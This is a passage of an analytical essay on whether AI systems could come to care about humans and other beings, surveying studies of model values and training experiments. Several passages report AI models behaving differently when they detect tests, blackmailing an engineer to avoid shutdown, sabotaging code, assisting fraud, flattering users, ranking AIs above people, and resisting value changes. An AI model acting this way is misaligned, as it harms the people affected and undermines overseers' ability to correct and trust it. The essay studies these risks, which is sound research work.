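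In October 2026 he returned to it at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, he began by warning that we don't give chickens rights because we think we are cleverer than they are. He then gave the example of a mother, who is far more capable than her baby but changes what she does when it cries. He wants people to think of AIs as mothers instead of assistants.

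Hinton also argued that a superintelligence that cared about us wouldn't rewrite its own code to delete the instinct, as some people worry it would, because it wouldn't want to stop caring. He compared it to a mother whose baby cries at night. She may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

The same reasoning explains why Häggström's paperclip maximiser would keep its goal of making paperclips, and it applies equally well here. But it applies only to an AI that already cares, and such an AI would preserve a faulty instinct as well as a sound one. If developers accidentally built a motherly AI that wanted its children never to grow up, its love for them would lead it to resist any attempt to correct it.

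Nobody has a method for producing the instinct. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) calls the proposal theoretical and notes that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligence would consistently put human safety first. Checking for the instinct would also be difficult, because an AI that notices it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. At Starmus, Hinton called this a "Volkswagen effect", after the company whose cars cheated in emissions tests.

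The biology of motherhood makes the comparison less comforting than it sounds. Maternal care evolved because it helps a mother's genes to survive. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours helping a relative when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a mother's sacrifice for her child if the child gains more than twice what she loses, because their relatedness is one half. An AI shares no genes with us, so its relatedness to us is zero, and no benefit to humans, however large, would satisfy the rule. Kin selection therefore will not make AIs care about humans as it made mothers care about their children, so people would have to find another way to make them care.

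Once the parental instinct exists, it can extend beyond kin. People adopt children and dote on kittens, which supports Hinton's case. This happens because a mother can't check who shares her genes, so the instinct responds to signs such as crying and large eyes. But those signs can mislead, as when a reed warbler keeps feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed her own eggs out of the nest. An AI with a similar instinct might devote itself to something that only resembled a human in need.

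Mothers also sometimes withhold care. A giant panda that has twins in the wild usually raises one and abandons the other. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented how human mothers have given up or neglected infants when food or help was short. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, parents left huge numbers of babies at foundling homes, where a large share of them died. Most of these parents were poor, which a superintelligence wouldn't be. But maternal instinct is also partial, and a mother bear devoted to her own cubs doesn't care for the young of others. If one company or country built the AI, it would matter a great deal which people the AI treated as its children.

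Other critics object to the role the analogy gives to people. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN in August 2025 that the analogy was the wrong way to frame the problem, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby has some control over its mother, since it can make her feed it, but she decides where they live and what medicine it takes. We accept this because babies can't make such decisions and will one day grow up. In Hinton's scenario, adults would never reach the machine's level.

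Hinton could answer that a good mother wants her child to become independent, and that his slide referred to people fulfilling their potential. He could also say that being a baby is better than being dead, which is hard to dispute if those are the only options. But a mother decides how much independence is safe, and human parents often get this wrong with children they love and understand well. An AI that wanted us to flourish would need some respect for choices it considered foolish, and maternal instinct doesn't obviously include that respect.

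### From evolved minds to trained ones

The human case is a single observation, but one observation can count for a lot. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that faint kindness of Christiano's sort is rare, and that only one in a thousand kinds of highly intelligent mind has it. They allow a 1 per cent chance that it is common and that nine in ten have it. They then look at the only such mind available, and find that it is kind:

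- If kindness is common: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009
- If kindness is rare: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

They should now be about 90 per cent confident that kindness is common. This is why Christiano finds it so strange to put the chance of a slightly kind AI near zero.

The calculation assumes that humans and AIs are samples from the same population, and they may not be. Human concern for animals draws on a shared history. We have bodies like theirs, we feel pain and fear much as they seem to, and our ancestors depended on one another in groups and raised helpless young. An AI has no such history. If these things made humans kind, the human case is good evidence of what intelligent aliens might be like, but much weaker evidence about a trained machine.

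Learning from human writing and being rewarded for treating users well might make a machine kind, whereas nothing ever rewarded our ancestors for treating chickens well. A model that copied human attitudes might put humans first, because the people who wrote its training text nearly always did, and in that respect the copying would be good for humans. But from the same text the model could learn a more general habit of favouring its own kind, or of discounting whoever is less intelligent, which would be bad for humans.

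The record is more useful as a check on arguments than as a forecast. People run sanctuaries for donkeys, which counts against the claim that a powerful mind must be indifferent to weaker ones. But people also kill 88 billion land animals for food each year, so a little kindness is not enough. How animals have fared has depended less on whether people cared about them at all than on what else people wanted from them. Developers have some influence over whether a machine cares and what else it wants. Unlike evolution, they can examine the results and try again, at least while the machine is weak enough for them to correct it.

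## What current AI models say and choose about humans, animals and nature

The simplest way to find out whether a machine cares about others is to ask it. Researchers give language models the questionnaires that pollsters and psychologists give people, and compare the answers. They also make models choose between two outcomes, such as saving one person or ten dogs. A forced choice is harder to dodge, because a model that says people and dogs both matter still has to pick which to save.

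In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models and 35 people sort the same 140 moral statements from most to least important, because two models can answer each question similarly but rank the values very differently. The ranking would matter a great deal to people living under a superintelligence, since almost any system could agree that human life is valuable and still rank other values above it.

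These tests can show which attitudes today's training methods tend to produce. If models from many companies share an attitude, and it gets stronger as models get larger, later models will probably have it too unless developers change something. But no questionnaire can show what a model would do if it had power and nobody could correct it. A model whose answers express care for rainforests may be disposed to protect them, or may only be good at predicting what a considerate assistant would write.

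### Attitudes to the environment

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models 17 statements from a German survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people took in 2024. Seven statements concern feelings, such as anger that Germany is missing its climate targets, and ten concern beliefs, such as that growth has natural limits. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both scales, and only four scored below it on both. Most differences were modest, and 22 models were within one standard deviation of the average. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin made a clear difference.

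The models' answers were less pro-environment on carbon pricing. Most set the right price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at between 50 and 200 euros, while Germany's environment agency estimates that a tonne does 300 euros of damage.

The answers also depend on the role assigned to the model or the user. The researchers tested three models with six professional roles, including a finance chief, an economically liberal politician and a campaigner for social and environmental justice. They told the model either that it had the role or that the user did. The politician's role lowered the scores and the campaigner's raised them. The table shows how far each model moved on average from its usual answers, on a chart that plots feelings against beliefs, each from 0 to 10.

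| Model | When the model had the role | When the user had the role |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

The usual scores of all 31 models lie between about 6 and 10, so a shift of two points is large. Playing a role on request is fairly harmless, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores shifted even more when it was told only the user's job, which looks like flattery. A superintelligence that adopted each user's view of nature would have no stable disposition to protect it.

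Even a stable high score wouldn't show that a model values nature for its own sake. Many of the 17 statements are about what nature does for people, such as whether protecting the environment improves everyone's health or whether we owe future generations a decent place to live. Someone who cared only about humans could agree with all of these. Others, such as outrage at plastic in the oceans, fit both concern for humans and concern for nature itself. None of the statements addresses whether a forest would matter if no person or animal benefited from it.

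Two statements elsewhere in the questionnaire come closer, saying that ecosystems have an inherent value that justifies investing billions, or trillions, to preserve them. But a model could reject them because it thinks ecosystems have no inherent value or that the sum is too high. Kunkel and colleagues report no separate results for these statements, and they warn against reading much into the money questions, since one model's answers can change by orders of magnitude when the question switches from billions to trillions. The study is good evidence that models favour environmental protection, but it can't distinguish between a model that wants clean rivers for people's benefit and one that would remove people to protect the rivers.

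### Recognising speciesism and condemning it

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models' attitudes to animals with 1,003 short remarks, such as a user's praise for a new pigskin jacket. A language model wrote the remarks and human reviewers checked them. The remarks cover 44 species and uses of animals from meat to circuses. The models judged whether each remark was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, they called 86 per cent of the remarks speciesist but only 34 per cent morally wrong.

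Those answers don't contradict each other, because someone can see that a remark puts humans above pigs and still agree with that ranking. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison, but most people would probably condemn far fewer than a third of the remarks. The 86 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because every remark in the set was speciesist and a model could have scored 100 per cent by always answering yes.

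The models' judgments closely follow Western habits. Models judged 28 per cent of the remarks about meat to be wrong, compared with 30 per cent for leather, 38 per cent for hunting and 49 per cent for fur. That order matches how readily Western countries restrict each practice rather than how much harm it does, since people kill far more animals for meat than for fur. In a separate task, four models nearly always refused to continue sentences about killing or eating a cat, dog or dolphin, but continued more than half of those about pigs, cows and chickens.

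Newer models did not consistently condemn more of the remarks than older ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30 per cent, and the later Claude Sonnet 4 condemned 21 per cent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results give no reason to expect concern for animals to grow automatically as models improve.

### Species or mental capacity

The same researchers gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had used with people. In one set, two boats are sinking and there is time to save only one. The models nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than American adults showed. But the models were less speciesist than people when asked about general principles, such as whether humans may use animals however they want. Their average scores ranged from 1.8 to 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, while American adults scored about 3.6.

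Another set of dilemmas suggests an explanation. In each, two patients are dying of the same disease, there is medicine for only one, and the question includes how mentally capable each patient is.

| Who needs the medicine | People's answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| A human and an equally capable chimpanzee | The human | No preference |
| A human and a less capable chimpanzee | The human | The human, in six of seven models |
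| A human and a more capable chimpanzee | The human | The chimpanzee in five models, no preference in two |
| Two humans who differ in capacity | A weak preference for the more capable | A strong preference for the more capable, in nearly all models |

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models ranked beings by mental capacity, whereas people ranked them by species. The questions emphasized capacity, and the models might have responded just as readily to an irrelevant detail if the questions had emphasized that instead.

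Ranking moral patients by capacity protects humans today because we rank highest. A superintelligence would rank above us, so a system that applied the same ranking could save one AI and let a hundred people drown. This is the moral extension risk described earlier, and the chimpanzee dilemma tests it almost directly on real models.

A system could also rank beings by how much happiness they can feel. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion essay, warns that this would favour AIs if they could get more pleasure than humans from the same energy. It discusses a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such minds "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that gives them 99.99 per cent of all resources and leaves humans the rest, on which humans could live very well. The essay objects that anyone who reasons this way would almost certainly choose the AIs if it became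 impossible to have both.

The medicine dilemmas don't show whether the models treat capacity as a justification for killing. Both patients will die if nobody acts, and a doctor could give the last dose to the more capable one without thinking it right to kill the other for spare organs. To find out, someone would have to ask the models about killing.

Loyalty is another possible reason to put humans first, but models seem to give it less weight than people do. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour that a sample of Americans had already rated. On average, the models judged cruelty and unfairness more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty less harshly. At almost every company, the larger models' ratings differed more from the Americans' ratings than the smaller models' did.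 Giving loyalty less weight may be good for humans, because a machine that valued it strongly might be loyal to other machines.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how much models value different lives. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a child surviving a terminal illness and OpenAI's model weights escaping deletion. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because a model with no real preference tends to pick the same letter, A or B, every time. Then they looked for a set of values that would explain all the choices.

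They assumed that the value a model gives an outcome varies randomly around an average μ, with a spread of σ. The chance that it prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth one unit more than y on average and both spreads are 0.5, the model prefers x about 92 per cent of the time.

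To compare lives, the researchers varied the number N in each outcome and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Each kind of life has its own a and b, and two amounts are equally valuable when their curves give the same U. In an invented example, if saving N dogs is worth ln N + 1 and saving N people is worth ln N + 5, then saving one person is worth as much as saving e<sup>4</sup> (about 55) dogs.

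By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist about as much as ten Christians. It valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. The method can also compare animal species, but the researchers highlight rates between groups of people and between people and AIs. They also found that as models grew, their preferences became more consistent and more alike across models. If the rates measure something real, a tendency to put AIs ahead of some people could therefore become widespread.

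There are reasons to doubt how meaningful the exchange rates are. The curve implies that saving two lives instead of one adds as much value as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000, which is a strange way to value lives. Unless a is the same for both kinds of life, the exchange rate also changes with the number of lives involved. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions also become much weaker when the question is reworded to make the choice clearer.

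Mazeika and colleagues had found that translations, typing errors and pages of unrelated computer code made little difference. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) changed the model's task instead. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rankings of human lives against each other, and of animals against each other, were among the least stable.

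A 2.47-fold change in the weight a system gives to human well-being relative to animal well-being could determine whether people live. In the example of the flooded valley, a system spares the thousand inhabitants only if it counts a unit of human well-being more than ten times as much as a unit of animal well-being. A system with a weight of 15 would spare them. If its weight were 2.47 times lower in another context, it would be about 6, and the same system would flood the valley.

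Some of the shifts concern AIs directly. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts, which included a news article. Neither the school essay nor the news article alone shows whether the model would put AIs before people in other contexts.

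### Whether stated values guide action

Preferences about lives matter much less if they don't affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) again found consistent preferences in seven newer models, including preferences about which animal species to save. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. If the models wanted the outcomes they had preferred, one might expect them to write better for those prizes. Other language models, judging without knowing the prizes, chose these entries 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models were able to write better, since the judges chose entries 77 per cent of the time when they had been written after a plea to try hard.

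This result is weaker evidence against the models having real values than it may seem, because a conscientious translator would work equally well whether the fee went to goats or giraffes. The models also wrote worse when the prize was plainly harmful, so some of their values do affect their work. But the experiment does show that a model can choose consistently between outcomes without working harder for the ones it prefers.

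A better test is whether a model will give something up to protect an animal. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive simulated tractors to bring in corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually uses two extra units of fuel on a trip that takes more than 20. Other obstacles include rocks and hay bales. All the models avoided the rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the controls, and when they killed animals, they did so by choice.

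In one version, the instructions say that the crew's score will depend partly on its morality, but don't define the word. With these instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra killed 0.4 per cent of the animals and GPT-4o mini killed 98.8 per cent. Of six models that reason before answering, five killed under 6 per cent. Without the instructions about morality, all six killed more than 84 per cent. Even when the instructions mentioned morality, adding a few lines about how the tractor works raised the share of animals Claude Sonnet 5 killed from 3 to 18 per cent.

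Those models killed animals for almost no benefit. The tractors never ran out of fuel, and GPT-5.6 Terra brought in the most corn while sparing nearly every animal. The argument that a superintelligence would spare humans because doing so would take so few of its resources depends on the system having some concern for them without being reminded. Most of these models showed little such concern for the animals. They may have cared less because the animals were simulated, although the instructions told them to act as though the shift were real.

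Sparing an animal isn't always a sign of concern for it either. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided hay bales as carefully as animals, to keep from damaging the bales. All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests they were partly protecting the farmer's property. In the sentence-completion task, by contrast, models accepted the killing of farm animals more readily than that of other animals. But the other animals in that task were cats, dogs and dolphins, while those in this one included opossums and wild boar.

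Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Jotautaitė and colleagues assume that their psychological questionnaires were in the models' training data, so the models may have learned which answers sound ethical. In the tractor game, a model that recognises that its morality is being scored could easily infer why there is a pig in the road, and might behave well only while it is being scored. Test recognition is a weaker explanation for the high kill rates under the plain instructions, because a model trying to look kind would have swerved.

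*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that written tests, including the ANIMA test of compassion for animals, don't measure whether a model acts on the concern it expresses. Even tests of action can give opposite results. Brazilek and colleagues compared four models on their tractor game and on a travel-booking test that doesn't draw attention to the harm to animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four at booking travel and worst at the tractor game. A superintelligence would need to do well at both, since it could harm people through plans whose dangers nobody had pointed out, as well as through choices with visible victims.

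## Training experiments on whether concern spreads to humans and lasts

Any concern that current models show for animals or nature is mostly a by-product of training for other purposes. A few research groups have tried to add it deliberately. They train a model to favour one kind of being, then test whether the concern spreads to others and whether it survives further training. Both results matter to humans, because a model that learned compassion from documents about foxes might extend it to us, but could then lose it after training on a few thousand unrelated examples.

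In midtraining, developers train a language model on extra documents after its main pretraining. In post-training, they then turn it into an assistant by showing it good answers and rewarding it for giving more of them.

### From animals to humans

The first experiment comes from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI to be compassionate towards animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is very small by current standards. They had a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, write roughly 3,000 documents, such as memos, research abstracts and news stories.

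The documents describe institutions that considered animal welfare and got better results, but none tells the reader to care about animals. Many also cite findings by Berkeley researchers that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. These findings are invented, as is a memo's claim that one project reduced the displacement of urban foxes by 65 per cent. For comparison, the experimenters trained another copy of the model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers, including one about the treatment of yaks on organic farms.

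They then gave both copies the ANIMA test, which has 26 questions. In one, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park. In another, a marine biologist who has discovered small creatures on deep-sea vents wonders whether to take dozens back to the laboratory. A language model grades each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether the answer acknowledges evidence of pain or suggests cheap ways to reduce harm. Refusing to discuss the subject earns a low score. Some control questions test whether the model being evaluated extends concern to things that plainly can't feel.

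The model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4 per cent. But the documents were much longer, so the first model learned from about 27 times as much relevant text. The experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the amount of text.

Another doubt is that the same Google model, Gemini, wrote the documents and marked the answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents written by different models, training on Gemini's produced a score of 46.7 per cent, against 37.3 for Grok 4 Fast's and 38.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5's. They suggest that Gemini is better at this kind of writing. It may also give higher marks to answers that sound like its own writing. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not yet compared its marks with those of human experts.

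To test whether the concern spread to people, the researchers trained a control model on documents about urban density. They asked both models questions about humans, such as how to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside an office. The animal-trained model gave more compassionate answers, although its documents had never discussed human welfare. If the training had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance less than once in a hundred tries (p = 0.007). The difference remained after further training on ordinary questions and answers (p = 0.009).

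This is good news for humans because it suggests that the model learned something more general than a habit of speaking kindly about foxes. But the evidence is thin. Only a handful of questions concerned compassion for people, and both models' answers to them often lapsed into gibberish or other languages. The paper also makes many comparisons without adjusting for the chance that some will look significant by luck.

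Even if the spread is real, it shows only that the model cares about humans, as the system that flooded the valley did. It doesn't show what the model would do when the interests of humans and other animals conflict, because a model can give kind answers about a homeless man and a fox without having to choose between them.

### What later training does to it

Companies put a model through a lot of post-training before they release it, so Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested whether the compassion would last. After 2,500 samples of training unrelated to animals, the document-trained model scored 47.9 per cent and the other model 41.7. After 5,000, the advantage had effectively vanished, with scores of 52.2 and 51.7 per cent.

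The documents still had some effect, however. In a separate comparison, also after 5,000 unrelated samples, a model trained on animal documents scored 55.7 per cent and one trained on urban density scored 44.8. The documents' lead over question-and-answer training disappeared partly because the question-and-answer model's score rose. Practice at answering questions seems to raise ANIMA scores by itself, so the test measures skill at answering as well as compassion. The original Llama model rose from 10 per cent to between 17 and 20 after ordinary training with no focus on animals.

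Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, asked whether the subject of the later training matters. They gave different kinds of post-training to copies of a Llama model that had already learned from 3,000 animal documents. Some copies learned from worked examples of either coding or general helpfulness, such as brainstorming and summarising. Others produced their own answers and received rewards for the better ones. The table gives all the copies' scores on 30 English questions from a later version of ANIMA.

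| Later training | Number of training items | ANIMA score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.2% |
| Examples of helpfulness | 5,000 | 35.7% |
| Examples of coding | 5,000 | 65.2% |
| Rewards for helpfulness | 1,500 | 15.4% |
| Rewards for coding | 1,500 | 30.3% |

The small rise after coding examples could easily be chance, but the fall after helpfulness examples is unlikely to be. One question comes from a farmer who is thinking of culling several hundred wild horses. The helpfulness-trained model explained how to get permits and what the cull would cost. The coding-trained model also called culling the quickest method, but it mentioned the difficulty of killing horses humanely and suggested fertility control and adoption.

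Seawell and colleagues suspect that helpfulness training changes the same parts of the model that hold its compassion, while coding mostly uses other parts. They add that a model trained to please its users learns not to bring up animals unless asked. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers didn't look inside the models to check.

Another possible explanation is that the helpfulness examples made the model worse at almost everything. Its score on the control questions fell from 56 to 22 per cent, and two of the 20 answers the researchers sampled were garbled. When a user asked whether a drilling project on Jupiter's moon Europa could justifiably kill 10,000 microbes, it replied that it was "not a space bot phycologist". The set of helpfulness examples is known for its errors. The reward-trained models showed the same pattern with a different set, but different systems judged the answers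 of the helpfulness and coding versions. Without a third subject for comparison, such as mathematics, the experiments can't show whether coding training protects compassion or helpfulness training damages it.

The researchers also ran a broader test of moral reasoning, in which many of the dilemmas concern people, such as a tired carer who keeps snapping at a grandmother with dementia. On the 67 English questions, the coding-trained model scored 71.9 per cent and the helpfulness-trained one 46.4. But in another run that included the English questions alongside Malay and Hindi ones, the gap on the English questions was only 2.8 points, down from 25.5. The researchers don't explain the difference, so this is weak evidence that helpfulness training reduces concern for humans.

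The rows on reward training may matter most for a superintelligence, because developers now rely heavily on rewards to make models better at long, difficult tasks. Here, rewards for coding halved the compassion score with fewer than a third as many training items, even though the training wasn't meant to remove compassion.

### Teaching a model that nature is useful

The next two experiments come from Bioaligned Labs, a nonprofit co-founded by Trent Northen of Lawrence Berkeley National Lab. In *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang (2026) wanted models to believe that living things are useful. They reasoned that an AI with this belief would be less likely to destroy organisms it might learn from.

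Their test contains 50 engineering problems. For each one, the model estimates the chance of success for three biological sources of ideas and three synthetic ones. In a search for a material stronger than carbon fibre, for example, the biological sources include the club of a mantis shrimp, and the synthetic ones include a library of artificial polymers. The score is the average chance given to the biological sources minus the average given to the synthetic ones.

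Northen and Wang trained two models, each with three billion parameters, on scientific papers about biological solutions. Before this training, both models rated biological solutions lower than non-biological ones. The gap shrank from 14.1 percentage points to 0.9 in a Llama model, and from 11.1 to 5.7 in a Qwen model. Neither model became noticeably worse at standard tests of ability. The researchers didn't check whether the change would survive further training.

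This trains a model to believe that the mantis shrimp is useful, not to care about it. A model that values the shrimp for its club has a reason to keep mantis shrimps until it understands the club. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence that kept humans for what it could learn from them. A superintelligence could also test the belief, and would drop it if the polymers turned out to be better.

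### Choices under pressure

The second paper from Bioaligned Labs comes closer to training a final goal. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prefer outcomes that are good for humans, the biosphere and the AI's own continued capability. The 557 core training documents include 198 accounts based on World Bank evaluations of real projects.

The researchers trained three versions. The lightest used plain training on the documents. The middle one gave extra weight to the words that matter most for decisions and added stories about repairing harm. The heaviest did both and quadrupled the capacity that training could adjust.

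The researchers then tested each version under pressure. In every scenario, at least one option is good all round and at least one does irreversible harm for a quick gain. The instructions start out neutral and become harsher over six levels. Along the way, they set a performance target, make it the only measure of success, threaten to shut the model down, and tell it to ignore side effects. The table shows how often each version chose irreversible harm in the 22 scenarios that allowed it.

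| Version | Threat of shutdown | Told to ignore side effects | Harshest level | Harshest level, with room to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14% | 64% | 77% | 91% |
| Lightest | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 32% |
| Middle | 0% | 4.5% | 18% | 50% |
| Heaviest | 4.5% | 23% | 32% | 41% |

With neutral instructions, none of the versions chose irreversible harm when they had to answer at once, so the untrained model would have scored perfectly on a test without pressure. All the versions also acted in 16 scenarios where action was right, such as dealing with crop pests, so the training had not simply taught them to refuse.

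The results in the last column are less reassuring. When the lightest version could write out its reasoning before choosing, its rate of irreversible harm at the harshest level rose from 1 in 22 scenarios to 7 in 22. This matters because a superintelligence would presumably also reason before acting.

Northen and Wang expected the heaviest training to give the most robust result, but it gave the least robust of the three. They speculate that heavy training makes a model fragile and less able to reason, but they don't know the cause. The difference may be smaller than it looks. At the harshest level it comes down to six scenarios, from a single training run of each version. Running the untrained model with a newer release of the same software changed its overall score by 0.054, while the gap between the lightest and heaviest versions was 0.082.

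A misleading instruction had a larger effect. The researchers told each model to talk warmly about sustainability but let the business figures decide. With no other pressure, the untrained model then chose irreversible harm in 91 per cent of scenarios, the heaviest version in 59 per cent and the lightest in 9 per cent. Training can therefore make it harder to talk a model out of its concern, but one paragraph of instructions still overcame the heaviest version in more than half of the scenarios.

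### When the three interests conflict

Most of these scenarios include an option that suits everyone. A superintelligence would sometimes face choices with no such option, like the one between the farmers and the wetland. Northen and Wang wrote 64 more scenarios in which helping humans, the biosphere or the AI could mean harming one of the others.

The trained models did much worse here. Even without pressure, the lightest and heaviest versions both made the choice that counted as a failure about 31 per cent of the time. At the harshest level of pressure, the lightest failed in 37.5 per cent of scenarios and the heaviest in 51.6 per cent. The paper gives no figure for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether the training helped.

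The paper also doesn't break the failures down by who was harmed. A model that sacrificed a village to save a forest could get the same score as one that did the reverse, and for humans that difference matters most. The researchers say they designed the training so that human welfare always counts and no option sacrifices people for nature. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't teach a model what to do when every option harms somebody.

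Including the AI's own continued capability among the three interests is also risky. It may make the arrangement attractive to the AI, but it gives the AI a reason to resist being switched off. If the AI came to value its own capability more than the other two interests, the people it was supposed to protect would be obstacles to its goals.

All four papers come from researchers who want AI to hold the values they are training into it, and who largely designed their own tests. This makes outside replication important, but it is no reason to dismiss the results, several of which are awkward for the researchers. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Bioaligned Labs have both released their models. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning has also released its questions, while Bioaligned Labs keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, which makes its results harder for others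 to check.

### Teaching the reasons

AI companies can experiment on much larger models, and they have their own views about whom those models should care about. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it talks to and those its actions affect, and includes the welfare of non-human beings that matter morally among the many things Claude should weigh. Anthropic doesn't specify how much weight each should get relative to the other. For now, it gives priority to safety, meaning that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight. If Claude complies, this protects people regardless of how highly Claude ranks them.

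In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to make such principles carry over to new situations. Their tests give a model a strong goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The model apparently learned more from the reasons than from the good behaviour.

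Training on situations so close to the test can improve the test result without fixing the model's underlying behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Three million tokens of advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked about as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

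Midtraining on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reward training. This is consistent with the results on animal compassion, because the rewards here were for harmless behaviour and so encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

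These experiments tested whether a model would refuse to wrong people, not whether it cared about them. Refusal may be enough for safety, as Carlsmith argued in the case of refusing to seize power. But the model itself has to be disposed to refuse, not only a character it plays. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model answers somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

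Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can end up with different values if their midtraining documents discussed different statements of principles. The same examples of good behaviour could therefore teach one model to protect people and another to protect something else.

### A larger experiment that didn't last

The clearest negative result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens). They trained one copy of the model on documents about AIs that chose well in tempting situations, and another on documents about AIs that chose badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not on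 safety.

On questions similar to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In ordinary conversations, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved about equally well, and both did as well as or better than the copy that had read about neither. When the copies acted as agents, carrying out tasks with tools, they did not differ significantly on average.

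One of the conversation tests measured sustained concern for human well-being in fields such as health, law and engineering. The copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs scored higher than the copy trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that training on descriptions of failures may make a model more likely to notice them. If so, training a model on documents about a kind AI does not reliably make it kind.

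The difference from Anthropic's results may lie in the documents, the later training or the tests. OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing between a good and a bad action, while Anthropic's described a whole character, and Anthropic followed them with training that had the same aim. Better methods have not removed the problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

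### A system that trains itself

In all these experiments, people chose what the model would learn next. A superintelligence might choose for itself, or design a successor. Hinton's argument about the mother and baby suggests that a system that cared about humans would try to keep caring. There is faint evidence of this in the smallest models, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh offered imaginary deals, such as better mathematical ability in exchange for less compassion. The animal-trained model seemed more reluctant than the control to accept changes to its values, in either direction. But on one version of the question, both models refused only about a fifth of the time, and a standard test of willingness to accept correction showed no difference between them.

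If the reluctance is real, it would protect bad values as firmly as good ones, as Hinton's maternal instinct would.

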